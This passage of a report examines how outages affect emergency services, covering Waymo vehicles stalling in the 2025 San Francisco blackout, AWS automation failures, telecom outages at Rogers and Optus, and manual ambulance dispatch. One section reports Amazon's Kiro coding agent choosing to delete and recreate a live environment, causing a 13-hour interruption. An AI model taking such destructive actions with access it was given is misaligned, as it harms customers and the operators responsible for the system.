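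If an AI system fails, the operator needs to know whether it can run without that system. If a rushed repair causes the outage, the operator can usually undo the change, but switching off the AI that found the flaw won't help. Rushed repairs seem to have been the main cause of the November 2026 outages in American banking and aviation. *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that officials attributed the outages to organisations installing too many patches at once to fix flaws found by AI.

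### The San Francisco blackout

The clearest case of AI getting in the way of emergency crews occurred on 20 December 2025, when a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and darkened many traffic lights. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 driverless Waymo vehicles spent some time in the affected area, according to a filing by Waymo (2026) with the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates passenger services.

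Waymo's software treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Sometimes a vehicle also sends a remote employee a request to confirm that it can go, and waits for the answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), published shortly after the blackout, reports that the company's vehicles crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. From about 5 pm, however, requests arrived much faster than usual and answers took longer, and some vehicles stood at junctions while they waited. At about 5:55 pm Waymo suspended its service and started parking vehicles or recalling them to depots.

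A small excess of requests is enough to cause this. If, for illustration, employees can answer 20 requests a minute and 25 arrive, the queue grows by five a minute. After half an hour, 150 vehicles are waiting, and the next to join will wait seven and a half minutes. Together the vehicles block the streets, even though each one behaves cautiously and correctly. A single blackout had made hundreds of them request help at the same time.

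Waymo counted 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the area that afternoon and evening. More than 96 per cent ended when the vehicle drove on by itself, and somebody had to retrieve the rest. Waymo cautions that the count includes vehicles stuck in ordinary traffic or waiting behind other cars, so it overstates the number of stops caused by traffic lights being out. The count is also a poor measure of the harm to responders because it treats a vehicle blocking an ambulance the same as one stopped on a quiet street.

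The city's evidence is more useful on that point. SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), a filing that the city's transport agency made on behalf of its police, fire and emergency management departments, identifies three occasions when Waymo vehicles hindered fire and ambulance crews:

- At 2:20 pm firefighters reached the burning substation and found a Waymo vehicle blocking traffic. They had to move it so that other units could get in.
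- An ambulance sent out at 5:14 pm met a disabled Waymo vehicle on its way. City staff called the company at 5:28 and again at 5:55. The ambulance arrived 40 minutes late.
- At 5:32 pm the fire department sent crews to a building fire in Chinatown. The first arrived within four minutes, but a Waymo vehicle blocked a later unit. The city had already sent robotaxi companies two messages to avoid the area.

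The city did not report what happened to the ambulance's patient. Dispatchers had trouble reaching anyone who could move the vehicles. Between about 3 pm and 8 pm they made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for first responders, lasting two hours and 36 minutes in total, and spent most of that time on hold. One person was on the line for 53 minutes. The calls occupied dispatchers on a day when San Francisco's 911 operators received 3,978 calls, compared with an average of 2,785. The mayor also texted the company himself, sending five messages in three hours. Mass Transit, a trade magazine, quotes one from 5:46 pm about a car blocking a fire engine on the way to the Chinatown fire.

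At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo acknowledged and apologised for the disruption. According to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority, the company said the surge in requests from vehicles had also delayed answers on the hotline. The same surge therefore left vehicles stuck and slowed the line for reporting them. A dispatch centre that depends on a supplier's helpline should assume that a widespread failure will overload it.

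The backlog does not explain all of the problems. Waymo says that its vehicles had no notable problems with dark signals in the first hours and that requests began to surge at about 5 pm, but firefighters met the vehicle at the substation more than two and a half hours before that. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that the blackout also disabled cellular networks. Remote help needs a connection, but it is unclear how much this contributed. Suspending the service did not quickly clear the streets. The city received the most reports between 6 pm and 8 pm, after Waymo had stopped taking passengers.

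The AI system, including the people it relied on, made an existing emergency worse. A substation fire caused the blackout, and the software recognised most of the unlit traffic lights. The failure was in the process for human confirmation, which Waymo had set up as a precaution when its fleet was smaller. The vehicles needed remote approval to cross junctions, which human drivers do not. Guidance on AI often recommends human approval as a safeguard, but the San Francisco blackout is evidence that approval can become a bottleneck when one event affects every unit at once.

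Waymo has since introduced an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic signals. It can also mark a region as blacked out, so that vehicles there ask for confirmation less often. This should shorten the queue of requests, but vehicles will make more decisions alone in conditions that originally seemed uncertain enough to need a person.

Responders had complained about robotaxis long before Waymo's larger problems during the December blackout. In roughly the first seven months of 2023, the fire department logged about 50 written reports of interference, according to the City & County of San Francisco's *Driverless AV Safety and First Responders* (2023). On 8 June 2025, dispatchers made five calls to Waymo's hotline, totalling 38 minutes, but got no effective response until the mayor's office stepped in by text.

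The California Public Utilities Commission asked Waymo in May 2026 how it would protect riders during operational disruptions, and the company described its incident teams and procedures. San Diego's transit system had objected to Waymo's expansion, citing the blackout and the danger of vehicles blocking trolley tracks. In *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026), commission staff ruled that such objections were outside the scope of their review and approved the expansion. Staff assessed whether Waymo's passenger safety plan met the rules, which is a narrower question than whether an ambulance could get through in another blackout.

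### An automation failure at Amazon Web Services

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents computing power and storage to other organisations. On the night of 19 October 2025, an outage began in one of its main regions, in Northern Virginia, and lasted about 14 and a half hours. AI was not involved, but AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* explains with unusual precision how automation can defeat its own safeguards.

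Computers find each other through the domain name system (DNS), which works like an address book. AWS uses a program called the Planner to draw up lists of addresses for its DynamoDB database. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, put the lists into use independently, so that if one copy fails the others carry on. Before starting on a list, an Enactor checks once that the list is newer than the one in use.

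That night one Enactor was unusually slow. While it worked through an old list, a second Enactor finished applying a much newer one and began deleting outdated lists. At that moment the slow Enactor overwrote the new addresses with its old ones, because its check had passed long before and was no longer valid. The second Enactor then deleted the old list, which left DynamoDB with no addresses and the automation in a state it could not repair.

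Engineers identified the DNS problem after 50 minutes. Their own tools depended on DynamoDB, and they had to get some of these working before they could make progress. They restored the addresses at 2:25 am, two hours and 37 minutes after the start, but the outage continued for nearly 12 more hours.

One reason was that the system managing AWS's physical servers had fallen behind while the database was down. When the database came back, the system tried to catch up all at once, and its attempts expired before it could complete them. Engineers had no established procedure for this, and eventually got it working again by limiting new work and restarting parts of the system. Later that morning, automatic health checks started taking working servers out of service, because new servers were not yet fully connected and the results kept switching between pass and fail. Engineers switched off the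 automatic removal at 9:36 am.

The disruption twice affected Amazon Connect, a telephone service for call centres. From 7:04 am until 1:20 pm, some callers heard busy tones or silence, and some staff could not sign in. AWS lists the affected products but not the customers, so the effect on responders is unclear. A utility that used Connect to take reports of power cuts would have needed another way to hear from the public that morning.

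AWS also had something close to a silent failure. It had moved its customer support site to another region, as planned, and had designed the site to bypass an account-checking system if that system stopped responding. The system instead kept responding with invalid answers, so the bypass did not start and the site locked out legitimate customers. Designers of a dispatch centre's fallback could easily make the same mistake with an AI service, by planning for it to stop responding but not for it to give wrong answers.

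Redundant copies of an AI agent could also interfere with each other, and recovery could take several times as long as the initial repair. The cause would probably be harder to find. AWS could reconstruct the order of events because its automation followed fixed rules, but CISA and its partners expect recovery from AI failures to take longer because a model's decisions are hard to explain. After the outage, AWS disabled the Planner and the Enactors worldwide until it had fixed the flaw, which an operator can do only if it still knows how to work without its automation.

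### The disputed interruption of December 2025

Two months later AWS had a much smaller problem, this time with an AI agent at its centre. Four people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool, make changes to a system that customers used. Kiro's solution was to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours, according to a summary of the report by the technology news site The Decoder. Amazon employees also described a second incident involving another Amazon AI tool, Amazon Q Developer.

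Amazon publicly rejected the report. It said the cause was user error, not AI, because someone had misconfigured access controls and the same thing could have happened with any tool or with manual action. The interruption affected only Cost Explorer, which helps customers track their spending, in one of 39 regions, and no customer contacted the company about it. Amazon called the claim of a second event entirely false.

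The two accounts of the December incident conflict less than the argument over them suggests. Amazon's statement does not deny that Kiro deleted the environment, and the Financial Times had already included the company's "user error" position in its story, as GeekWire pointed out. The disagreement is largely about which step to call the cause. Loose access controls allowed the tool to delete the environment, and the tool then did so. Amazon is right that a person with the same access could have deleted the system, but its explanation does not address whether a competent engineer would have chosen to.

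Amazon also has a commercial interest here, since it sells these tools to its customers, and the newspaper's sources were unnamed. On balance, the fairest description of the first incident is that AI carried out the damaging step using access people had given it. The second incident is unresolved.

Neither account mentions any effect on responders. The incident is relevant because utilities and network operators use similar tools to maintain software, and a coding agent working on an outage map would be in the same position as Kiro. Amazon responded by requiring a second person to review access to live systems. In an emergency, with the map down and one tired engineer on duty, operators would be tempted to skip that review.

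### Losing a model by government order

An AI system can also become unavailable without malfunctioning. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, to withdraw its two most advanced models. They returned 19 days later, on 1 July, according to an October 2026 analysis in Lawfare, a legal publication, of what it called a de facto licensing system for AI models.

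The length of the outage is striking for planners because backup batteries last hours and generators last days. Many contingency plans also assume that a supplier is trying to restore service as fast as it can. Here the supplier could not restore service without the government's agreement, so more work by engineers would not have shortened the outage.

The effect on utilities, network operators and the security teams that protect them is unclear. A utility might not have known that a product it used ran on a withdrawn model. CISA and its partners advise operators to have vendors disclose which AI their products contain and where the models run. They also suggest asking whether a product can work on the operator's own premises without constant access to the vendor's cloud. A local copy would normally keep working after an online service is withdrawn, though it may be a weaker model.

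Operators could switch to a competitor's model, which might take minutes for a tool that drafts emails. Switching would take longer for a tool that ranks alarms in a control room, because the new model will make different mistakes and staff will need to test it first. An operator that has already tested a second model can switch sooner. If many organisations have the same second choice, they may all switch to it on the same day.

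### What reporting leaves out

The documented cases come from roads and cloud computing, not from power grids, phone networks or ports. This does not show that AI works better in those other sectors, because passers-by can film a stalled robotaxi, while only a few employees see a bad recommendation in a control room.

Companies decide much of what becomes public. AWS promises a public summary when a problem has broad and significant effects on customers. The October outage met that threshold. The December interruption fell far below it, and AWS never publicly shared its internal report, according to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*. The threshold makes sense for customers, who do not want a report on every small fault, but it also hides the small incidents that would show how coding agents go wrong before an agent does serious damage.

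Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported that Waymo at first declined to tell regulators how many vehicles had stalled, citing trade secrets. Waymo voluntarily released the total three weeks later, but at the March hearing it still would not say how long disabled vehicles had blocked traffic or how many vehicles each remote employee looked after. The city needs the number of vehicles per employee to judge whether the queue would form again with a larger fleet.

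Public records are also incomplete. San Francisco's transport agency found 42 reported incidents involving driverless vehicles between 2 pm and midnight on the day of the blackout, compared with six on the previous Saturday. It considers the 42 a serious undercount because staff were busy keeping services running and reported some incidents only verbally. Waymo knew of two occasions when first responders had moved its vehicles, while the city had documented at least four.

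Reports can also overstate failures. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority wrote that over 1,500 robotaxis had stalled, confusing the number of stops (1,593) with the number of vehicles that made them (829). Headlines about AI outages tend to be more certain than the evidence justifies. *DHS Says AI Could Be Responsible For Outages* (Edwards, 2026) reports a suggestion by the Homeland Security secretary, who had heard it from a technology expert.

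Cybersecurity has well-established channels for sharing information about attacks. Participants in CSET's workshop saw no equivalent for AI and were unsure what would count as an AI incident or which incidents to report. Even an imperfect definition helps. California regulators could ask for the number of robotaxi stops because they had already defined a stop as lasting two minutes.

A reporting rule would still miss silent failures, since staff can only report what they notice. The failures in San Francisco and at AWS were noticeable because cars stood still and computers stopped responding. If dispatch software sent an ambulance to the wrong address, the log would probably show only that the crew took a long time to find the house.

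## Major outages that cut off emergency services

Several recent outages have cut large numbers of people off from emergency services. As far as investigators have established, none began with an AI system, but they are the best record of how responders lose their own tools, because investigators could question the engineers involved and reconstruct events almost to the minute.

### Rogers, July 2022

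Rogers is one of Canada's largest phone and internet companies. At 4:43 am on 8 July 2022, during an upgrade, its staff deleted a filter from some of its routers, the devices that direct data through a network. Within 15 minutes, its mobile, landline and internet services had failed across the country, cutting off more than 12 million customers. Rogers restored most service by about 7 am the next day. *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024), a technical review by Xona Partners commissioned by Canada's telecommunications regulator, traces the sequence of events.

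The filter had limited how much routing information the outer routers passed to the core routers at the centre of the network. Without it, the core routers received more than their memory could hold and crashed. A limit on how much routing information each core router accepted would have prevented this, but Rogers had not set one. Its mobile and landline services shared the same core, as they do at many carriers, so both failed together.

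The deletion was part of the sixth phase of a seven-phase upgrade. Rogers had at first rated the upgrade as high risk, but its risk-scoring algorithm rated this change as low risk because earlier phases had gone well. Staff therefore did not have to test the change in a laboratory or get approval from more senior people. Xona Partners does not describe the algorithm as AI, but a model trained on past changes could make the same mistake, because five successes are weak evidence about a sixth change of a different kind.

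Engineers normally reach distant routers through a management network, but Rogers' ran over the core network that had crashed. So did the phones and internet connections that staff used to talk to each other. Employees reached the operations centre just over two hours after the outage began, and Rogers sent SIM cards from rival carriers to its remote sites after almost five hours. Engineers could not see the error logs at first, and because Rogers had made several changes that night, they didn't know which one to reverse. They began with the core routers instead of the outer routers that were flooding the core. They took about 14 hours to find the cause.

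Many customers could not call 911 during the outage. Rogers' masts were still transmitting, so phones stayed on the Rogers signal instead of switching to another carrier, even though the core network behind the masts was down. Some calls got through on older 2G and 3G equipment when the core briefly came back, and some newer phones automatically looked for another carrier. Customers could also have reached another network by removing their SIM cards, but Rogers did not tell them this.

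Dispatch centres heard about the Rogers outage late. At 6 am, Rogers' chief technology officer told his counterparts at two other carriers, Bell and Telus, about the outage and warned them of possible cyberattacks. Bell and Telus also deliver 911 calls to dispatch centres, but Rogers did not ask them to alert the centres until 8:39, almost four hours after the outage began. Rogers said its operations centre had no connection until then. Xona Partners pointed out that someone outside the operations centre could have sent the notice, and the 6 am contact suggests this was feasible.

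In the United States, rules adopted in November 2022 give carriers 30 minutes to notify dispatch centres after discovering an outage that might affect 911. Canada had no such requirement. Its regulator later began requiring carriers to report outages to it within two hours, according to Global News, but these reports reach dispatchers only if someone passes them on.

Rogers also could not deliver public emergency alerts. Pelmorex, the company that distributes alerts in Canada, learned of the outage from the media and then contacted Rogers. The next alert to reach Rogers customers went out nearly 37 hours after the outage began.

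Rogers handled the restart better. Millions of phones trying to reconnect at once can overload a network that has only just recovered, so its engineers let them back gradually, as they had learned to do in an April 2021 outage. Amazon had no established procedure for the same kind of backlog in 2025. Since its outage, Rogers has built a separate management network, given its incident teams backup connections from other carriers, and begun to separate its mobile and landline cores.

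### Optus, November 2023 and September 2025

On 8 November 2023, an outage at Optus, Australia's second-largest carrier, lasted about 16 hours and left some 2,500 people unable to reach emergency services. Both figures are best treated as approximate because they come from WSWS (2025), a socialist news site hostile to the company. Optus later said it had reconfigured its routers to handle the kind of change that triggered the outage (ABC, *Telcos to be forced to share real-time outage information*, 2024).

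The Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of the official inquiry, the Bean Review, according to the Department of Infrastructure. One of them led to the creation of the Triple Zero Custodian. Less than two years later, emergency calls on Optus's network failed again.

Shortly after midnight on 18 September 2025, Optus and its contractor Nokia began a routine firewall upgrade. RNZ reported that a review for Optus's board by infrastructure executive Kerry Schott found at least ten mistakes. Optus gave Nokia incorrect instructions, and Nokia chose a method that shut down key equipment without redirecting calls. Ordinary voice calls still connected by another route through the network, but emergency calls failed.

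During the Optus outage, about 75 per cent of emergency calls from South Australia, Western Australia, the Northern Territory and parts of New South Wales failed for almost 14 hours, according to Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Triple Zero Outage at Optus* (2025), an engineer's commentary on the review. ChannelNews' *Optus Outsourcing Blamed For Loss of Control In Deadly Triple Zero Outage* reports that 605 people tried to call, which means that roughly 450 could not get through. It links the outage to two deaths, while earlier accounts had linked it to four, as ACS's *Optus staff may face termination over fatal Triple Zero outage* notes. Such links are hard to prove because nobody can be sure that an ambulance would have arrived in time.

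Among ordinary outages, this one comes closest to a silent failure. Customers could still call their friends, so they had no reason to suspect a problem until they needed an ambulance. Dispatchers had little sign of a problem either. If the failed calls were spread evenly over the four regions and 14 hours, each region was missing about eight calls an hour, while calls from other carriers kept arriving.

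Five people told Optus's call centre that emergency calls were failing, but staff did not escalate the warnings, according to Ground News' *Australia's Optus September Outage Review Flags Urgent Protocol Gaps*. A call centre that mostly deals with bills and broken handsets will probably treat one such report as a fault in the caller's phone, but five in one night are harder to dismiss if someone sees them together.

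Phones were again supposed to fall back on another carrier's network. TelSoc, an Australian telecommunications society, said the question of why so many failed to switch was unresolved. According to WSWS, some phones took so long to switch that callers gave up. Even a minute is a long wait when someone has stopped breathing, and if the caller hangs up and redials, the phone may have to start its search for a network again.

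Schott also concluded that Optus had lost effective control of its network operations after outsourcing critical work, ChannelNews reported. No AI was involved, but a company that lets an AI agent maintain its network is in a similar position. Its staff give instructions without seeing how the agent carries them out, and they may not know enough about the work to spot a mistake.

### The Iberian blackout, April 2025

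At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, electricity failed across mainland Spain and Portugal. Much of the region had no power for ten hours or more, and by 22:55 Spain had restored only 55 per cent of its supply. The Spanish government later attributed the blackout to technical causes, not a cyberattack.

Telecommunications traffic fell by 90 per cent in Portugal and 80 per cent in Spain during the Iberian blackout, according to Data Centre Magazine's *Iberian Outage Hits Telcos* (2025). The Portugal Post's *Portugal's Internet and Phone Networks Caught in Power Grid Crisis* reports that the blackout affected 14.6 million connections in Portugal, citing the country's communications regulator, ANACOM.

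ANACOM found that access to the emergency number 112 was severely restricted on fixed networks but worked wherever at least one mobile network was still running, according to Lusa's *Anacom calls for better public warning in future blackouts* (2025). Old copper telephone lines carried power from the exchange, but a fibre connection needs a powered box in the caller's home. Replacing copper with fibre has therefore removed a fallback that many older people still expect to work.

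Mobile masts stayed on only as long as their batteries or generators lasted. As these ran down and demand surged, Portuguese operators took aggressive steps to save energy, according to *From Vulnerability to Resilience*, an analysis by the mobile operators' trade association, GSMA. Operators differed much more in Portugal than in Spain. The Portuguese operator MEO probably kept at least tens of thousands more subscribers connected through the day than it would have with weaker backup power.

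All the operators faced the same blackout, so much of the difference between them presumably came from what each had spent on backup power beforehand. ANACOM's president acknowledged that operators' backup systems had not been prepared for such an event, according to INESC TEC's *The blackout that left millions unreachable across the Iberian Peninsula*. Phone service returned with the power, in Porto before Lisbon, because the grid operator restarted the grid from the north.

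Responders had trouble reaching each other too. Spanish ambulance crews usually receive jobs over mobile networks or TETRA, a digital radio system for emergency services. Some services also had older VHF radios, which can work without a mobile network, but crews rarely used them and many crew members did not know how to. Managers who needed extra staff could reach off-duty colleagues only through commercial phone networks. In Portugal, the company SIRESP runs a TETRA network for responders. According to INESC TEC, it was one of three communications systems that dominated public discussion afterwards.

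No ambulance service in Spain had a contingency plan for a blackout, so crews improvised. They suspended non-urgent transport to free ambulances for the surge in demand. Most filling stations could not pump fuel, so crews tracked each ambulance's fuel, along with its batteries and oxygen. Ambulances parked at hospitals plugged into the hospital's generators. Traffic lights were out, and firefighters were busy freeing people from lifts. Patients who used ventilators or oxygen machines at home had to find electricity, and at least one died when a ventilator stopped. Hospital ventilator teams looked after these patients in some regions, and ambulance services in others.

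In Asturias, in northern Spain, calls to the ambulance service fell slightly during the blackout, probably because some people could not get through. Dispatchers could mistake such a drop for fewer emergencies. Most of this detail comes from ambulance staff's own accounts and one region's call figures, so it is good evidence of what kinds of problems arose but not of how often they occurred.

### The United States, November 2026

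*Six days, six outages* (Kerravala, 2026) lists six large organisations in the United States that had serious outages between 12 and 17 November 2026: Microsoft, the business software company Workday, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), United Airlines, JPMorgan Chase and Apple. None of these outages is known to have cut off 911, but two show how dependencies fail.

Microsoft's cloud office services, including email and the Teams messaging service, failed for nearly 24 hours on 12 November. According to Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026), a hidden Windows defect made email gateway servers freeze under heavy load. Three ordinary conditions had coincided: maintenance had reduced capacity, Teams traffic had moved to the same servers, and North American use was at its peak. The system automatically moved traffic from the frozen servers elsewhere. Kerravala reports that safeguards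 meant to contain regional problems failed and that the fault spread worldwide.

A Microsoft outage affected health care providers, among other organisations, according to *Microsoft services are returning after an outage* (Holt, 2026). Emergency services around Phoenix lost email and some other communications but kept responding to calls (Caffrey, 2026, *Microsoft outage disrupts Valley agencies, but emergency services continue*). Their dispatch evidently did not depend on Microsoft's office software. The outage also disrupted Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, and Defender, its security software. An agency that buys email, AI tools and security software from one supplier can lose all of them at once.

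At about 3:30 pm Eastern time the next day, instability spread through 17 of the FAA's 22 en route centres, which control aircraft between airports. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy halted all departures nationwide, and they did not resume until 8:15 pm. The FAA counted about 12,462 cancelled flights, though the halt did not cause all of them (Hanson, 2026, *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling*).

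According to *FAA chief explains cause of chaos that hobbled U.S. air traffic* (Mitchell, 2026), FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford told Congress on 1 December that a technician had forced through a router installation in El Dorado, Arkansas, after the first attempt failed. The technician worked for L3Harris, the contractor that runs the FAA's telecommunications network. A flood of messages then overloaded ageing copper lines. The FAA counted about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds. Its early findings also pointed to radar equipment in Amarillo, Texas, and the network stabilised once L3Harris blocked both sites.

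The companies disagree about the underlying cause. L3Harris says two types of router were incompatible and a recent switch from copper to fibre made the problem worse. The manufacturer says its router worked as the installer had configured it. Investigators had not reached a final conclusion when L3Harris published its account, according to EconoTimes' *L3Harris Says Router Incompatibility Triggered FAA Nationwide Ground Stop* (2026), which cites an unnamed source.

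According to Roda's *When nobody checks the work*, the FAA's backup communications run on the same network as its main ones, so there was no independent fallback. Halting departures was a form of degraded mode that let controllers concentrate on aircraft already in the air. Dispatch centres have no equivalent because callers' emergencies cannot wait. The halt lasted less than five hours, but the FAA expected up to 5,000 more cancellations the next day and did not expect a full recovery until the Sunday, according to Hays Post's *What is known so far about why flights were grounded nationwide* (2026).

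Roda reports that nobody has linked either failure to AI. Microsoft ruled out AI agents as a cause. The FAA had expanded SMART, an AI system for planning air traffic, to the whole country three days before the halt, but officials did not link the expansion to the halt. The timing explains why people were suspicious but isn't evidence of a fault in SMART.

Senator Mark Warner argued that AI contributed indirectly to the outages by finding security flaws faster than organisations could safely fix them. *Old infrastructure, AI-driven fixes behind wave of US outages* (Kitson, 2026) reports his argument and says experts blamed the same rush, along with old, overcomplicated systems. The evidence on the FAA's halt fits that explanation badly, because the technician was replacing a router as part of a move from copper to fibre, not fixing a security flaw. Microsoft's bug dated from July.

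The claim could fit the outages at JPMorgan and Apple better. Those companies gave only brief explanations, a software bug and an internal update, which neither support it nor rule it out. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said there was no proof the outages were connected, and Warner himself cautioned that the inquiries were unfinished.

### Fallbacks that worked

Because inquiries are held after failures, they are a poor guide to how often fallbacks fail. On 20 May 2025, three weeks after the Iberian blackout, a phone network fault hit 112 lines in several Spanish regions. Catalonia redirected the calls to other numbers under its contingency plan, and its civil protection unit described the disruption as minimal, according to Catalan News' *Phone network incident affecting 112 emergency number resolved*. Valencia, the Basque Country and Aragon instead published substitute numbers, which is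 a weaker fallback because callers have to hear about the new number before they need it. Andalusia's problems lasted less than an hour and a half.

Rogers' failure got a review of several dozen pages, while Catalonia's success got a short news story, so the long reviews alone give the impression that emergency calls are never rerouted. These reviews can show that a weakness exists, and often how it works, but not how common it is. The companies under investigation also supplied much of the evidence, and Optus commissioned the review of its own 2025 outage.

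### What an AI origin would change

Rogers' engineers lost the network they needed for the repair, and Amazon's engineers had similar trouble with their own tools in 2025. After a simple crash, engineers need a separate way into their systems, largely regardless of the cause. The management network that Rogers has since built would work whether a person or an AI system had deleted the filter.

An AI system that is still running and changing settings would make a lockout worse. Engineers would have to regain access and also remove the AI system's access, and a separate management network would not help much if the AI system had a login for it. An AI tool that had no part in the failure could shorten the search for a cause. Rogers' engineers spent 14 hours on that search, but they lacked the error logs for some of that time, and an AI tool would have lacked them too. Companies are cutting the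 staff who maintain these systems, Kalle Lyytinen, a professor at Case Western Reserve University, said in Kitson's AFP article. If they replace those people with AI, fewer will be left who can work out what the AI did.

In several of these outages, the fallback depended on the network that had failed. The FAA's backup ran on its main network, and Rogers customers' phones stayed connected to Rogers' masts instead of switching to another carrier. AI would probably make this problem worse, because it is harder to notice that systems share an AI model than that they share a cable.

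Another problem is that phones can stay connected to a mast that no longer carries calls. Carriers can make these phones search for another network by switching off the mast. This also works after an AI failure, provided staff can switch off the mast without the AI system.

Dispatch centres would probably learn of a silent AI failure even later than they learned of the Rogers and Optus outages. Rogers knew within minutes that its network had collapsed but took almost four hours to tell the companies that connect 911 calls. Because ordinary calls still worked, Optus took most of a day to fix a fault that five customers had reported. An AI system that wrongly blocked one emergency call in ten would be harder to spot than either outage.

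Carriers know how many emergency calls their customers start and how many connect, so AI software or a fairly simple alarm could also warn staff when the second number drops. On the Optus network, the share of emergency calls that connected fell to about 25 per cent and stayed there until the afternoon. The alarm has to run separately from the system it checks, or one fault may disable both.

Mast batteries drain at the same rate whatever caused the power cut, but an AI cause could make the repair take longer. If an AI system has put the grid into a state that engineers don't understand, they may need hours to work out which readings to trust before they can safely restore power. If the search for the cause took as long as it did at Rogers, a mast with eight hours of battery would lose power well before the search ended. AI that manages energy use at masts might make the batteries last longer,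 but an operator could not rely on it if the same product had caused the blackout.

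## Measured effects of losing computers and working by hand

When dispatch software or a hospital's records system fails, staff carry on by hand. Most contingency plans rely on this working, and plans for a failed AI system probably will too. Auditors have examined manual dispatch, and medical researchers have measured what happens to patients when hospitals lose their computers.

### A dispatch centre on paper

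The *CAD Outage Paper Working Procedure* (2023) sets out how South East Coast Ambulance Service (SECAmb), in England, runs its two control rooms when the computer-aided dispatch (CAD) software is down. Spare laptops keep a running list of open calls, and staff print it as soon as the software fails. For each new call, the call taker fills in a card with the address, the caller's number, the reason for the call, and whether the patient is conscious and breathing. A stand-alone copy of the triage software still guides the questions.

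A runner checks that the handwriting is legible and takes the card to the gatekeeper, a colleague in an orange tabard who stands between the call takers and the dispatchers. The gatekeeper sends back incomplete cards. Another runner takes complete ones to the dispatcher for the area, who reads the details to a crew by radio. The crew then reports every stage of the job by voice, from setting off to handing over the patient.

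For the most urgent calls, the call taker holds up a purple card and the top copy of the call card as soon as the minimum details are written down, and a runner takes the top copy while the conversation continues. For every other call, the runner waits until the call taker has finished the triage questions.

To work this way, the service suspends training and office work so that everyone with control-room training can help, and managers may cancel breaks. Clinicians who normally assess patients by phone from home have to come in. Volunteer responders stand down. Dispatchers can no longer run a desk in the other control room remotely, and clinicians stop their routine second check of less urgent calls. Callers to the service's non-emergency line have to ring again to reach another provider.

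Once the software works again, the technical team decides when staff return to it. Trained staff first enter the calls that no ambulance has gone to yet, in order of urgency, and then the rest. Staff write the new computer reference on each card, and a data team checks the entries for mistakes. Until they finish, some of the service's call records exist only on the cards.

This system copes well when software stops, but less well if the software was wrong before it stopped, because the printed list comes from the live system. If an AI tool had been entering wrong addresses for an hour, they would be on the printouts too, and crews would keep following them.

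### What limits the number of calls

The number of calls a centre can handle on paper depends on how many trained people are in the building and how long each call takes them. Another step is often slower than call taking.

Suppose a dispatcher sends ambulances to 12 incidents an hour. With working software, the details appear on the crew's screen and each incident takes about two minutes of the dispatcher's time, or 24 minutes in the hour. On paper, the dispatcher might need a minute and a half to choose an ambulance without a map, another minute and a half to read out the details, and 20 seconds for each of six progress reports from the crew. At five minutes per incident, the 12 incidents would fill the whole hour.

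If a storm then raises the rate to 16 incidents an hour, four more join the queue every hour. After two hours eight are waiting, and the next caller waits 40 minutes before anyone sends an ambulance. A second dispatcher would shorten the queue by taking over half the area, while extra call takers would make it grow faster.

These timings are invented, and a real queue would form sooner because calls come in bunches. But the example shows why South East Coast recalls everyone it can. It also suggests that time of day matters, since there are few trainers and managers to recall at three in the morning.

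The service keeps at least 20,000 cards in stock, which it expects to last about ten outage days. That is about 80 cards an hour, day and night, across both control rooms.

### Dispatch outages on record

The emergency call agency in the Australian state of Victoria lost its dispatch software five times between May and September 2013, for between 1.1 and 3.3 hours, according to the Victorian Auditor-General's Office's *Emergency Response ICT Systems* (2014). Staff went back to using index cards and runners, a process from the early 1990s according to iTnews' *Victorian emergency dispatch systems fail six times in eight months*. The agency received an emergency call every 13 seconds on average, so about 900 calls would have come in during the longest failure.

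All five failures delayed the dispatch of police, fire and ambulance units. The auditors described the delays as significant in the two longest failures (2.5 and 3.3 hours), as would be expected if a queue kept growing. They did not give the delays in minutes, so the size of the effect is unknown. None of the failures happened during high demand, and a failure during a bushfire would presumably have been worse.

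The auditors called the agency's performance unsatisfactory when it dispatched using handwritten cards, although it routinely tested its backup systems and its staff were familiar with them. This was mostly because dispatchers lacked information. They had no map, could not see where the vehicles were, and had no computer help in choosing one. Crews also received information more slowly and in less detail. Practice makes dispatchers quicker at filling in cards, but without the missing information they still cannot tell which ambulance is nearest.

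Victoria has had to go back to paper since then. Sciberras, Ton and Godde reported in *Triple-zero software 'hanging by a thread'* that a 90-minute power cut left the software out of full service from 12.30 am until 4 am. Godde's *Pen and paper deployed as emergency system crashes* describes another outage, which began at about 5.30 pm and lasted almost two hours. The agency said its staff were highly trained in the backup procedures. That may well be true, but the auditors had criticised the procedures themselves.

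Staffing can be a problem before the software fails. During an outage in Washington, DC, call takers filled in four-part forms, which runners distributed to the police, fire and ambulance desks. The phone system, which is separate from the dispatch software, was working. The agency's director acknowledged that a 54-second wait was too long and blamed a shortage of staff, according to Fox 5 DC's *DC addresses problems with 911 call center response following outage*. An agency already short of staff will struggle to spare people as runners.

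It is much harder to establish whether dispatch outages cause deaths. EMS1, a trade site for ambulance staff, reported that a man died after Baltimore police had repeatedly asked for medics who did not come. Emergency workers confirmed that the dispatch software had malfunctioned that night, but investigators had not said what killed him, and medics can be late for many reasons. The better evidence comes from hospitals, because they record who died and when, while dispatch centres don't routinely track patients after they reach hospital.

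### Deaths in hospitals under attack

When ransomware locks a hospital's computers, clinicians may lose medical records, the imaging system and drug-dispensing equipment all at once. They can't recover old scans by asking the patient, as a dispatcher can ask a caller to repeat an address. They write notes on paper and often treat patients without knowing their history.

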